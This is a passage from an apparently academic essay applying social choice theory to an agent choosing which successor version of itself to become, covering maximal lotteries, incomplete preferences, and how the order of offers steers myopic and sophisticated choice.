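Brandl and colleagues further support the method by proving that adding voters never leads to a worse lottery by the new voters' combined preferences. For the majority agent, taking a new criterion into account therefore can't produce a worse lottery by that criterion. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that a rule can't guarantee this if it always selects one definite option and selects the option that beats all the others whenever there is one.

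Anonymity transfers least well from voters to criteria, because voters have a claim to equal treatment, whereas an agent may reasonably care more about one criterion than another. Suppose it gives criteria 1, 2 and 3 weights of 3, 5 and 4. It then prefers A to B by 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, B to C by 3 + 5 − 4 = 4, and C to A by 5 + 4 − 3 = 6. These strengths are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, so the lottery is again 1/3 on A, 1/2 on B and 1/6 on C, with nothing on A−. Criterion 3 has more weight than criterion 1, yet C, which criterion 3 ranks first, gets half the chance of A, which criterion 1 ranks first. If any criterion had more than half of the total weight, the cycle would disappear and the agent would choose that criterion's top option for certain. Because the result depends on the weights in these ways, it can be no more definite than they are.

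Even with equal weights, the agent has to accept that larger margins count for more. Suppose it kept its original rule and preferred one lottery to another whenever the first was better by at least two criteria. It now has to choose between the die roll and a lottery that gives 35% to A, 40% to B and 25% to C. By criterion 1, the new lottery produces the better successor with probability 0.37, and the die roll with probability 0.30. The new lottery also wins by criterion 2, 0.35 to 0.32, but the die roll wins by criterion 3, 0.38 to 0.28. So the die roll loses by two criteria to one. Adding up the margins would give a tie, because the large margin on criterion 3 cancels the two small ones.

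Brandl and Brandt point out that majority rule applied directly to lotteries may leave none unbeaten. The minimax theorem guarantees an unbeaten lottery only for an agent that adds up margins, and the majority agent's preferences between successors don't commit it to adding them up. This gap seems more serious than the choice of weights, because an agent that doesn't add up margins may have no maximal lottery to weight.

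### Before and after the draw

The case for rolling the die is that, before it lands, the agent prefers no other option to rolling, whereas for each successor on its own there is another the agent prefers. But the agent prefers rolling only to A− and lotteries that include A−. The roll scores exactly zero against A, B and C, so the agent is indifferent between rolling and becoming A. An agent with ordinary utilities would have no comparable reason to roll, because an average of several utilities can't exceed the highest of them.

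Suppose the agent rolls a two, which selects A. It is indifferent between accepting A and rolling again, but it strictly prefers C to A. If it can still choose, it will choose C, even though it judged the random procedure unbeatable before rolling. The verdict therefore lasts only if the agent doesn't reopen the choice.

This limits a reply that Brandl and Brandt make to the money pump. They argue that the pump works by offering the options a few at a time, and that an agent free to choose among all mixtures would take its favourite and never want to exchange it. That is right as long as the agent keeps the mixture. In their main example, 100 delegates divide a national budget, and majority preferences are cyclic among three of the four proposals. The method gives two thirds of the weight to one proposal and one sixth to each of the other two. This blended budget is the final result, so nothing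 remains to be drawn. But when an agent draws its successor at random, it gets a single successor, and the cyclic preferences again rank another option above it.

Developers of language models already use the same solution in a setting where this matters less. In the standard method, people compare pairs of responses and developers train a reward model that gives each response a single score, which can't represent a cycle. Under idealised conditions, these scores rank responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes learning the preferences between pairs directly and then computing a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot!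 Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show that this approximates a maximal lottery, and report that it handles non-transitive preferences better than the standard method. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, offer a faster way to reach the equilibrium, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which mostly generate images. Many versions also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, which shifts the result away from the pure lottery. A language model draws a new response each time, so its developers are choosing the lottery itself, whereas an agent choosing a successor may draw only once and have to live with the result.

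Before the roll, the agent has nothing to gain from planning to reopen the choice. Suppose it expects to switch once, to whichever of A, B and C it prefers to the one it draws: from A to C, from B to A or from C to B. Its overall chances of becoming each are still one third, so any resources spent on switching are wasted. Rolling again only when the result is A is worse. The overall chances become 1/9 for A and 4/9 each for B and C, and the agent would rather become B outright than face those odds. These are good reasons to decide in advance that the first roll is final. They are much weaker once the die shows a two, because the agent is then comparing A with C and the original odds no longer describe its situation.

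A similar puzzle comes up when someone tosses a coin to decide which of two people should receive a good. If tossing was better than picking one of them, why not toss again after the coin has landed? Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, answer that a second toss would undo the fairness of the first. If the coin is tossed again only when the first toss favours one particular person, that person has a one-quarter chance overall and the other has three quarters. On their view, the equal chance benefited both people, and keeping to the result preserves that benefit. The majority agent can't easily use this answer, because A, B and C don't yet exist and have no claim to an equal chance of existing. The agent could regard its three criteria as claimants that deserve equal treatment, but this would be a further value that its preferences between successors don't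 include.

In self-modification, though, the draw also changes who can reopen the choice, since any further change is up to A once the agent has become A. If A has inherited the cyclic preferences, it will want to become C. If A judges successors by criterion 1 alone, it will stay as it is, because that criterion ranks A first. The result then lasts because A no longer has the cycle. A successor chosen without a lottery would have been just as stable if it judged by a criterion that ranked it first.

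## How many successors survive when preferences have gaps?

The unanimity agent has three undominated successors, A, B and C, whereas the majority agent has none. The number of candidates left to an agent like this depends on the rule it uses to handle gaps in its preferences.

### A set of utility functions

Besides completeness and transitivity, expected utility theory requires independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes the preference between them. Continuity means, roughly, that if a preference holds for every lottery in a converging sequence, it also holds at the limit.

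In 2004 the economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok worked out what happens if only completeness is dropped. As Leonetti (2022) explains in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, the agent then has a set *U* of utility functions, instead of a single one, such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*,

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E_p[*u*] ≥ E_q[*u*] for every *u* in *U*

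where E_p[*u*] is the expected value of *u* under *p*. This is a multi-utility representation. The agent strictly prefers *p* if no function scores *p* lower and at least one scores it higher. If some functions favour *p* and others favour *q*, the agent has a preferential gap. Leonetti proves that the theorem also covers countably infinite lists of outcomes, if each lottery has finitely many possible results, but that it fails for uncountable ones.

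A single utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. A set of functions can vary in more ways, because adding a weighted average of its members never changes the preferences it represents. If every function in the set assigns *p* at least as high a value as *q*, so does the average. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when rescaling, adding constants, averaging and taking limits turn them into the same larger set. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) derives a similar set for agents that are also uncertain about the state of the world, and notes that it reduces to one function if preferences are complete.

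The unanimity agent's criteria only rank successors, so comparing lotteries also requires numerical scores. Suppose each criterion gives 3 points to its top successor, then 2, 1 and 0. The three resulting scoring functions all put A above A− and disagree about every other pair, as before. Their average ranks A first, then C, B and A−. Adding this average as a fourth function leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so the agent still doesn't prefer A to C.

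### Undominated but never best

The most permissive rule, maximality, allows any undominated option. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1974, is stricter. It allows an option only if at least one function in the agent's set ranks it first or tied for first. Both rules allow A, B and C and exclude A−, which scores below A on every function.

The rules can disagree about compromises. Suppose an agent scores three other successors on two functions:

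| Successor | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |

X scores higher than Z on function 1 but lower on function 2, so the agent has a preference gap between them. The same is true of Y and Z, and of X and Y. Z is therefore undominated. But if function 1 gets weight *w* and function 2 gets 1 − *w*, X scores 10*w*, Y scores 10(1 − *w*) and Z scores 4. At least one of X and Y always scores 5 or more, so Z is not best under any weighting.

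Levi describes a similar case in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), in which two leaders, Tony and George, must agree on what to do in a war. One wants to leave at once and the other wants to stay, and each rates a phased withdrawal closer to his worst option than to his best. Levi holds that they may leave or stay but may not choose the phased withdrawal. He considers maximality, which permits the phased withdrawal, too weak a standard.

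Which successors Levi's rule permits depends on whether the set of functions includes weighted averages. If Z scored 6 on both functions, neither would rank it first, but their equally weighted average would, giving Z 6 and X and Y 5 each. Levi argues that an agent should count the averages as permissible because they preserve every comparison on which the original functions agree. Without them, the rule would forbid Z, a good compromise, and would allow at most one successor per function, apart from ties, however many candidates there were.

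The strongest reason to reject the original Z is that the agent prefers a coin flip between X and Y to Z, although it prefers neither X nor Y alone to Z. The coin flip scores 5 on each utility function. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents with a set of probabilities instead of a set of utilities. If the set is convex and includes its boundary, then for any option that is never best, some mixture of options that are sometimes best has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore agree for such a set when the agent can choose any mixture. They can still disagree if part of the boundary is missing.

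So Z is dominated for an agent that can randomise, and Levi's rule adds little. An agent that can't randomise has a better case for Z. X and Y each score 0 on one function, while Z scores 4 on both, so a cautious agent that judges successors by their lowest score would choose Z. A coin flip that the agent can't use doesn't seem to make that choice irrational.

### Treating equals alike

A third rule, Richard Bradley's strong maximality, excludes every option that loses to another, then every option the agent considers exactly as good as an excluded one, and so on until no more can be excluded. Bradley (2015) defends the rule in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* by arguing that if an agent is indifferent between two options, it should either allow both or exclude both.

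His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as equal. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, since each is clearly better at one subject. She doesn't rank Ann against Carol, because their ranges overlap in both subjects. Maximality allows Ann and Carol, since neither loses to anyone. Strong maximality allows only Ann, because Carol is equal to Bob, who loses to Ann.

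The teacher's preferences aren't transitive, and Bradley argues that they needn't be. Transitivity would force her to rank Ann above Carol, although the marks don't distinguish them. He requires only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. For a finite list of options, strong maximality allows at least one option from every menu exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent. Preferences also have a completion, a ranking without gaps or cycles that keeps all the existing strict preferences, exactly when they meet this condition.

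The example is less convincing when the teacher considers another student. Suppose Dora has the same English range as Carol but 86–96 in maths. The teacher ranks Dora above Carol, but she still ranks Dora and Bob equal, because each is clearly better at one subject. Carol is as good as Bob, Bob is as good as Dora, and Dora is better than Carol, which violates Suzumura consistency. If Bob, Carol and Dora are the only candidates, strong maximality excludes Carol, then Bob, then Dora, leaving nobody. The teacher seems to be calling Bob and Carol equal when she really has a gap between them, since even a large improvement in Carol's maths wouldn't break the supposed tie.

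An agent with a multi-utility representation has transitive preferences, and Bradley proves that strong maximality agrees with maximality when preferences are transitive. The unanimity agent therefore keeps A, B and C under all three rules. The majority agent's cycle violates Suzumura consistency, and strong maximality leaves that agent with no options.

### A thousand candidates

Three of the four successors survived in the small example, and many can also survive when the list is long. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible successors, and each criterion ranks them in an independent random order. On average, about 7.5 successors are undominated with two criteria, and 28.8 with three.

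To see why, line the successors up from best to worst on criterion 1. Only a successor ahead of the *k*-th in the line can beat it on every criterion. With two criteria, the *k*-th successor therefore survives if it is the best of the first *k* on criterion 2. All *k* are equally likely to be the best, so its chance is 1/*k*. Adding these chances gives the average number of survivors:

H₁₀₀₀ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

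With three criteria, and successors listed from best to worst on criterion 1, the *k*-th survives if none ahead of it is better on both criterion 2 and criterion 3. This is the two-criteria problem for the first *k* successors. On those two criteria alone, an average of H_k of them survive, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*. Each is equally likely to survive, so the *k*-th has a chance of H_k/*k*. Adding these chances from *k* = 1 to 1,000 gives an average of 28.8 survivors among 1,000 successors. Repeating this step gives the averages for more criteria.

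| Number of criteria | Average number undominated out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

Adding candidates has a smaller effect than adding criteria. With a million candidates instead of 1,000, the average number of survivors rises from 7.5 to 14.4 for two criteria, and from 28.8 to 104 for three. An agent with a few criteria can therefore discard nearly all of a long list. An agent that has ten unrelated criteria, and rejects a candidate only when another is better on all ten, keeps more than three quarters of 1,000 candidates.

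Real criteria are rarely independent. If successors that score well on one criterion usually score well on the others, fewer survive. If two criteria rank the successors in exactly opposite orders, all 1,000 survive. E-admissibility may exclude some of the survivors, but how many depends on the scores as well as their order.

### When the results are uncertain

So far the agent has known which successor each choice would produce. Now suppose it must choose between two patches whose results depend on a coin flip. B− is again a copy of B that every criterion ranks directly below B.

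| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | A− | B− |
| Improved patch | B | A |

A fair coin decides whether each patch produces a version of A or a version of B, and the improved patch produces the better versions. If the coin lands heads, the improved patch produces B and the plain patch produces A−. If it lands tails, the improved patch produces A and the plain patch produces B−. In both cases, the agent has no preference between the two successors. This is a case of opaque sweetening, a puzzle from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010).

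Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe two principles that conflict here. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible result, the first gamble is at least as likely to produce something at least as good, and for some result it is more likely to. This favours the improved patch. Statewise Maximality allows an agent not to prefer one gamble to another if, however the coin lands, the agent won't prefer the first gamble's result to the second's. This allows the plain patch.

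The principles can't conflict if the agent's preferences are complete. If such an agent doesn't prefer the result of the improved patch, the result of the plain patch must be at least as good. If this holds however the coin lands, the improved patch can't offer better chances. When preferences have gaps, not preferring one result no longer means that the other is at least as good.

A multi-utility agent prefers the improved patch, because every function in its set gives A a higher score than A− and B a higher score than B−. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because the lotteries in the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok include only results and their probabilities. Using them already assumes that it doesn't matter whether heads or tails leads to a given result.

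One argument for allowing the plain patch is that the agent would have no preference for the improved patch if it knew how the coin had landed, so it can apparently adopt that attitude now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that deferring to better-informed attitudes in this way fails in other cases. Suppose one gamble gives A on heads and A− on tails, and another gives A− on heads and A on tails. The agent will prefer one to the other once it knows how the coin has landed, but it should be indifferent beforehand. Defenders of the plain patch therefore need to explain why an agent should defer to a future lack of preference but not to a future lack of indifference.

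Another argument is that only final results matter, and choosing the improved patch can't lead to a result the agent prefers. One way to make this precise is to ignore every state in which the agent has no preference and compare gambles by the remaining states. Francis and Gustafsson show that this produces a cycle. With three equally likely states, their example looks like this for the unanimity agent:

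| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | A− |
| Gamble 2 | A− | A | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A− | A |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 in state 2, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 in state 3. In each comparison, the agent has preference gaps in the other two states. If it treated those gaps as neutral, it would prefer gamble 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, although all three give equal chances of A, A− and B. An agent whose preferences had gaps but no cycles would therefore acquire a cycle.

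Francis and Gustafsson propose looking instead at the considerations behind each preference. In their example, someone can't choose between law, which pays better, and poetry, which is more fulfilling. One gamble gives law on heads and poetry on tails. The other gives poetry on heads and law on tails, with an extra dollar of salary either way. The gambles are equally good for fulfilment, and the second is better for money. Similarly, the improved patch offers better chances by each of the agent's three criteria.

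They also argue directly for Stochastic Dominance, in three steps:

- Call an agent coin-flip indifferent between two results if it doesn't care which of them comes with heads and which with tails. Francis and Gustafsson prove that if an agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, it is also coin-flip indifferent between X and Z. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and that states in which two gambles have the same result can be ignored.
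- Take an apple and an orange, between which the agent has a gap, and add poison, which is worse than both in every respect. The agent should be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the poison, because no gap is involved. The same goes for the poison and the orange. So it must be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange.
- By the same reasoning, the agent can swap the results of the plain patch, so that it gives B− on heads and A− on tails, without making it better or worse. The improved patch gives a better result than the swapped patch however the coin lands, so the agent must also prefer it to the original.

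A critic can still reject one of the assumptions. Francis and Gustafsson accept that transitivity may be less compelling if gaps are rational. In *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) defend Competitiveness, a principle much like Statewise Maximality, and reject Hare's theory, prospectism, because it conflicts with that principle. But the argument from coin-flip indifference seems stronger than the arguments for the plain patch. The critic has to explain why swapping heads and tails should matter when the prizes are an apple and an orange, but not when they are an apple and poison or an orange and poison.

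The dispute also affects the compromise Z. The agent prefers neither X nor Y to Z, so Statewise Maximality allows it not to prefer the coin flip to Z. Stochastic Dominance doesn't require that preference either, because neither outcome of the coin flip is at least as good as Z on both functions. The case for the coin flip depends on averaging each function's scores for X and Y, which requires a stronger assumption than the one that favours the improved patch.

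### Several permissible answers

The unanimity agent doesn't reach a verdict if a verdict has to specify a single successor. Richard Bradley distinguishes the choices that preferences permit, those they require and the one the agent actually makes. The agent's preferences explain why it doesn't become A−, but if it becomes B, they don't explain why it became B rather than A.

Levi describes the result as an obligation to choose one of the E-admissible options, though the agent may choose any of them. In this sense the unanimity agent has a definite verdict to become A, B or C. If it is already B, it may stay B or become A or C, so the verdict gives it no reason to preserve itself. A verdict is more informative when it excludes more options. Narrowing 1,000 candidates to seven or eight is more useful than narrowing them to 765, which leaves most of the decision unmade.

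A list of permitted options also works less well when the agent chooses in stages. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Brian Hedden about someone who can't rank a safari against a scuba holiday, even when one of them comes with an extra $50. On Monday, they put $50 in one of two boxes, which contain the tickets for the two holidays. On Tuesday, they take one box. If they put the money with the safari tickets, they don't prefer the safari with $50 to the scuba holiday without it. But if they then take the scuba box, they end up worse off than if they had put the money there. Bradley concludes that an option isn't always permissible just because the agent prefers nothing else available at the time. Similarly, an agent that first decides whether to improve A− or B−, and then which successor to become, could improve A− to A and still become B−, although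 it could have become B.

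## Does the order of offers decide which successor the agent becomes?

An agent may encounter its possible successors one at a time, compare each with its present form, and switch whenever it prefers the newcomer. This is myopic choice, since the agent judges each step without considering what may come later. Suppose also that every successor inherits the same three criteria and combines them in the same way. The successors then differ in what they can do but agree on how any two of them compare.

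The majority agent starts as A and receives offers of C, B and A−, in that order. It accepts C, which ranks above A on criteria 2 and 3, then B, which ranks above C on criteria 1 and 2, and then A−, which ranks above B on criteria 1 and 3. Each change is an improvement by the agent's own preferences, yet A− is worse than A on every criterion, and the agent would have refused it as a first offer. The sequence works like a money pump, except that nobody has to profit from it. A run of software updates in an unlucky order would have the same effect.

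### Where each order leads

If the only candidates are A, B and C, the last one offered wins. One of the other two survives the earlier comparison, and in a three-way cycle the last option always beats that survivor. Whoever decides which option comes last therefore decides what the agent becomes.

With A− included, the agent can start in any of four forms and be offered the other three in six orders. The table shows how often it ends in each form if it is offered each of the others once.

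| Starts as | Ends as A | Ends as B | Ends as C | Ends as A− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A− | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The agent never ends in the form it started in. Each form loses to at least one candidate, so the agent gives up its original form at some point, and that form isn't offered again.

If offers can repeat, some agenda (order of offers) can lead the agent to any member of the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members all beat everything outside it. *Complexities of Majority Voting*, a teaching text on voting theory, notes that every member of the top cycle begins a chain of wins that runs through all the options. Reversing the chain gives an agenda that ends with that member. For A−, the chain is "A− beats B, B beats C, C beats A", and reversing it gives the offers of C, B and then A− that took the agent from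 A to A−.

An agent inside the top cycle never leaves it, because it prefers its present form to every option outside the cycle. How much the order of offers can affect the outcome therefore depends on the size of the top cycle. The majority agent's top cycle contains all four successors.

### How far a series of improvements can go

McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that the top cycle can be enormous when the options vary along two or more dimensions. In his model, each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that a point unbeaten in majority votes almost never exists. Without one, a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other.

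McKelvey later extended the result beyond preferences based on distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) covers voters with continuous utility functions, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey adds that an agenda can reach virtually any point, even if there is another point that every voter prefers.

A single agent can be in the same position. *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* (Feld and Grofman, 1990) suggests that one person may have several ideal points and choose by a kind of internal majority vote. Suppose an agent's successors differ in two numerical settings, and its three criteria have ideal points at (0, 2), (−1.73, −1) and (1.73, −1), the corners of an equilateral triangle. Successors rank higher on a criterion the closer they are to its ideal point, and the agent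 follows the majority of the criteria.

| Settings of the successor | Distance from ideal 1 | Distance from ideal 2 | Distance from ideal 3 | Criteria that favour the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the starting form | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | |
| (0, −1.9) | 3.90 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2 and 3 |
| (−3.3, 0) | 3.86 | 1.86 | 5.13 | 1 and 2 |
| (3.3, 3.8) | 3.76 | 6.95 | 5.05 | 1 and 3 |

The agent makes three switches, each favoured by two criteria, and ends up further from all three ideal points than when it started. With more offers, someone could lead it as far away as they liked.

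Feld and colleagues show that moving the agent far takes many offers. Their result uses the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. In the example, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle, and its radius is 1. A single offer can move the agent at most two radii further from the yolk's centre, so moving it from the centre to a distance of 20 takes at least ten offers.

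The steps also have to get longer. In the table, the agent moves by 1.9, then 3.8, then 7.6, jumping back and forth across the space. Limiting the size of each step therefore greatly restricts outward movement. Feld and colleagues calculate that with a yolk of radius 1 and steps no longer than 6, one offer can add at most 0.58 to the distance when the agent starts at 10, and at most 0.20 when it starts at 30. Without the limit, one offer can add at most 2. An agent that changes itself only by small patches would thus be much harder to move far outward than one that accepts complete rewrites.

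Some of the theorem's assumptions suit a single agent better than a parliament. Voters who know the agenda may vote against their immediate preference to get a better final result, but a myopic agent never does. Whoever picks the offers must know the preferences in detail, which is more realistic when the agent is a program whose criteria an outsider can read. The agent must also act on tiny differences. In the table, criterion 1 favours the second switch by a distance of only 0.04, so an agent that ignored such small gains would refuse it.

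McKelvey's theorem assumes that the options fill a continuous space, and of its assumptions this one fits self-modification worst. Programs change in discrete ways, and many combinations of settings wouldn't produce a working successor. The theorem is still a good reason to expect large cycles when candidate successors are plentiful and varied, but it doesn't establish that any particular agent has one.

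### Offers to an agent with gaps

The unanimity agent prefers A to A− but cannot rank any other pair. If it judges offers one at a time, it needs a rule for candidates it finds neither better nor worse than its present form.

The agent could replace itself only with a successor it considers better. An agent that starts as A, B or C then stays that way, and one that starts as A− can only become A. This rule never leaves the agent worse off by all its criteria, but the outcome depends heavily on which form the agent starts in. Two agents with identical criteria can remain A and B indefinitely, though neither considers its own form better than the other's.

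The order of offers still matters under this rule if more than one candidate improves on the starting form. Suppose the agent begins in a form that all three criteria rank last, and then meets A, B, C and A− once each in random order. It takes the first offer and keeps it, unless that offer is A−, which it later trades for A. It ends as A half the time, as B a quarter of the time and as C a quarter of the time. If A− were not offered, A, B and C would each have a one-third chance.

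The agent could instead accept any successor that it doesn't rank below its current form. It would then swap A for B and B for A−, because it has no preference between the two options in either swap, even though it would have refused to swap A for A− directly. This rule treats each preference gap as indifference. If the agent were truly indifferent and its preferences were transitive, such swaps couldn't leave it worse off, because each new form would be at least as good as the last.

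The order of offers still matters if the agent tosses a coin whenever its preferences don't rank two options. If it starts as A, then meets B and C, and ranks none of the three against each other, it ends as C with probability 1/2 and as A or B with probability 1/4 each, because C has to win only one toss while A and B must each win two. Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, gives the same odds for someone who goes through three musical recordings in a fixed order and chooses between any two with equal probability.

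Accepting a replacement only if it is better is clearly the safer rule, but it favours the agent's present form even though the agent doesn't prefer staying as B to becoming C.

### When offers come at random

Suppose instead that the offers come at random. At each step, the majority agent is offered one of the other three forms, each with probability 1/3, and switches if it prefers that form to its current one. It never stays in one form permanently, because it always prefers some other form to its current one, but the share of time it spends in each form converges to a fixed value.

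Write *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the long-run shares of A, B, C and A−. Over a long period, the agent must enter each form as often as it leaves it. As A, for example, it leaves only when C comes up, and it becomes A only from B or A−. All offers are equally likely, so the factor of 1/3 cancels out and four equations remain:

- for A, *a* = *b* + *d*
- for B, 2*b* = *c*
- for C, *c* = *a* + *d*
- for A−, 2*d* = *b*

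The last equation gives *b* = 2*d*, the second then gives *c* = 4*d*, and the first gives *a* = 3*d*. The shares must add up to 1, so *d* is 1/10. In the long run, the agent spends 30% of its time as A, 20% as B, 40% as C and 10% as A−, whatever form it starts in. It changes itself at 13 of every 30 offers on average.

The same method applies to the unanimity agent if it replaces itself unless the newcomer is worse. It spends a third of its time as A, a quarter each as B and C, and a sixth as A−. It spends more time as A−, the plainly inferior form, than the majority agent does, even though its preferences contain no cycle.

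The maximal lottery gives A, B and C a third each and an inferior copy nothing, whichever copy is on the list. With random offers, the shares are quite different and depend on the copy. If A− weren't available, A, B and C would each get a third. If B− replaced A−, A would get 40%, B 30%, C 20% and B− 10%.

How often each candidate appears also affects which successor the agent becomes. Suppose that for every appearance of A, C appears ten times and B and A− appear a hundred times each. The agent then spends about 75% of its time as A−, because the candidates that could displace A− are rare. Someone who can't choose the order of offers can still steer the agent by offering some candidates often and others rarely.

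Random offers can be much less harmful when the options fill a space and the criteria nearly agree on a centre. Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1984), in *Limiting distributions for continuous state Markov voting models*, study a process in which each new proposal is drawn at random from those that beat the current one. They find that under majority rule the process has a long-run distribution. If the ideal points are close to an arrangement with an unbeaten point, most of the probability lies near the middle, even though majority preference cycles through the whole space. Leading an agent to an extreme successor therefore usually requires someone to choose the offers for that purpose.

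### An urn of candidates

Another procedure based on random comparisons does approach the maximal lottery. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. In every round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls, relabels the one with the less preferred option to match the other, and puts both back. In a small fraction of rounds, set by the mutation rate, a random ball gets a random label instead, so that no option disappears for good.

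Brandl and Brandt prove that if the mutation rate is low enough and the urn is large enough for that rate, the mix of labels stays close to a maximal lottery most of the time. One of their simulations ran a three-way cycle for 500,000 rounds, with 5,000 balls and a mutation rate of 4%. All the balls began with the same label, but the mix moved to roughly equal shares and mostly stayed there.

The paper also considers a version in which all voters take part in every comparison and the majority decides. This is equivalent to a single voter with cyclic preferences, so it applies directly to the majority agent. The urn approaches a maximal lottery in which every win counts equally, whether by two criteria to one or by all three. For the majority agent, this lottery again gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

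A− nearly vanishes because its opponents also come from the urn. When the balls are split evenly among A, B and C, a ball marked A− wins against B but loses against A and C, so it loses twice as often as it wins. By Brandl and Brandt's equations, a mutation rate of 1% leaves only about 0.4% of the balls marked A−. If the urn held equal numbers of all four labels and the balls were never relabelled, A− would win nearly 19% of the rounds.

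An agent that replaces itself has no such memory. A− keeps coming up as often as before, however many times it has lost, and the agent takes it whenever its present form is B. To use the urn, the agent would have to keep its present form while it compared candidates, then draw its successor from the urn. It would also have to set the mutation rate high enough for the size of the urn, or the urn would hold only one label most of the time. Adding a ball for the winner instead of relabelling the loser wouldn't work, because the mix would keep shifting unless one option beat all the others. Even a perfect urn only supplies the lottery, so the agent would still prefer another successor to the one it drew.

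### Who sets the order

An outsider can control the order of offers if the agent waits for them, as it might if its developers supply all its updates. If the agent generates its own candidates, its search procedure sets the order. Yildiz models a decision maker who goes through a private list, comparing the option in memory with the next one and keeping the winner. People may start such a list from a familiar reference point, group similar options, or order it to save mental effort. A program might similarly start with the smallest code changes or the candidates that are easiest to test.

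None of these considerations is among the agent's three criteria, yet the agent always chooses whichever of A, B and C the search finds last. It may not notice this, since each of its comparisons is correct by its own preferences. But an outsider who knows its choices between pairs and sees it choose C from all three can infer that C came last.

Letting the agent choose its own search order wouldn't solve the problem. To prefer one order to another, it would have to compare the successors they lead to, and those comparisons are cyclic. A myopic agent also doesn't look that far ahead.

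Changing the procedure works better. Feld and colleagues point out that in ordinary parliamentary practice the status quo enters the voting last. The agent could likewise compare all the other candidates with one another, then compare the winner with its present form. Each pass then ends with either its present form or something it prefers to that form, so A can never lead to A−. An agent that starts as B or C always stays as it is, and one that starts as A becomes C in two of the six orders.

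Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990), in *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight*, describe a memory-based rule under which a committee accepts a new proposal only if it beats the current decision and every earlier one. Its members could argue that they shouldn't adopt something worse than a position they have already improved on. With this rule, the majority agent goes from A to C and stops there, because B beats C but loses to A. It ends as A if it starts as B, as B if it starts as C, and as C if it starts as A−. In this example, the order of offers makes no difference as long as every candidate comes up. The order can matter in other cases, but the rule never ends with a covered option such as A−.

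The drawback is that the agent must sometimes refuse an offer it prefers. As C, it turns down B because of A, a form it has already abandoned. Each successor must also inherit the record of earlier forms and respect it, which a purely myopic agent has no reason to do. Miller and colleagues prove that voters who correctly anticipate all later votes reach the outcome the memory rule would give if the proposals came in reverse order, so foresight can have the same effect as this kind of memory.

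## Do foresight and commitment settle the matter?

A myopic majority agent that starts as A accepts C, then B, then A−, and ends up worse by all three of its criteria. An agent that knows the whole series in advance can decide in other ways. In sophisticated choice, it predicts its later choices and treats those predictions as fixed when it chooses now. The economists Robert Strotz (1955) and Peter Hammond (1976) wrote early accounts of this approach. In resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in a 1990 book, the agent adopts a plan at the start and carries it out, even when it would otherwise do something else.

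### Reasoning backwards

Suppose the agent expects the same three offers, C, B and A−, and knows that refusing any of them ends the series. Every successor inherits the three criteria and the majority rule. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, reasoning from the last offer back to the first.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A− | A− | B | accept |
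| Second: B | A−, through the third offer | C | refuse |
| First: C | C, because it will refuse the second offer | A | accept |

The agent becomes C and stops there. This is a definite verdict, and it avoids A−.

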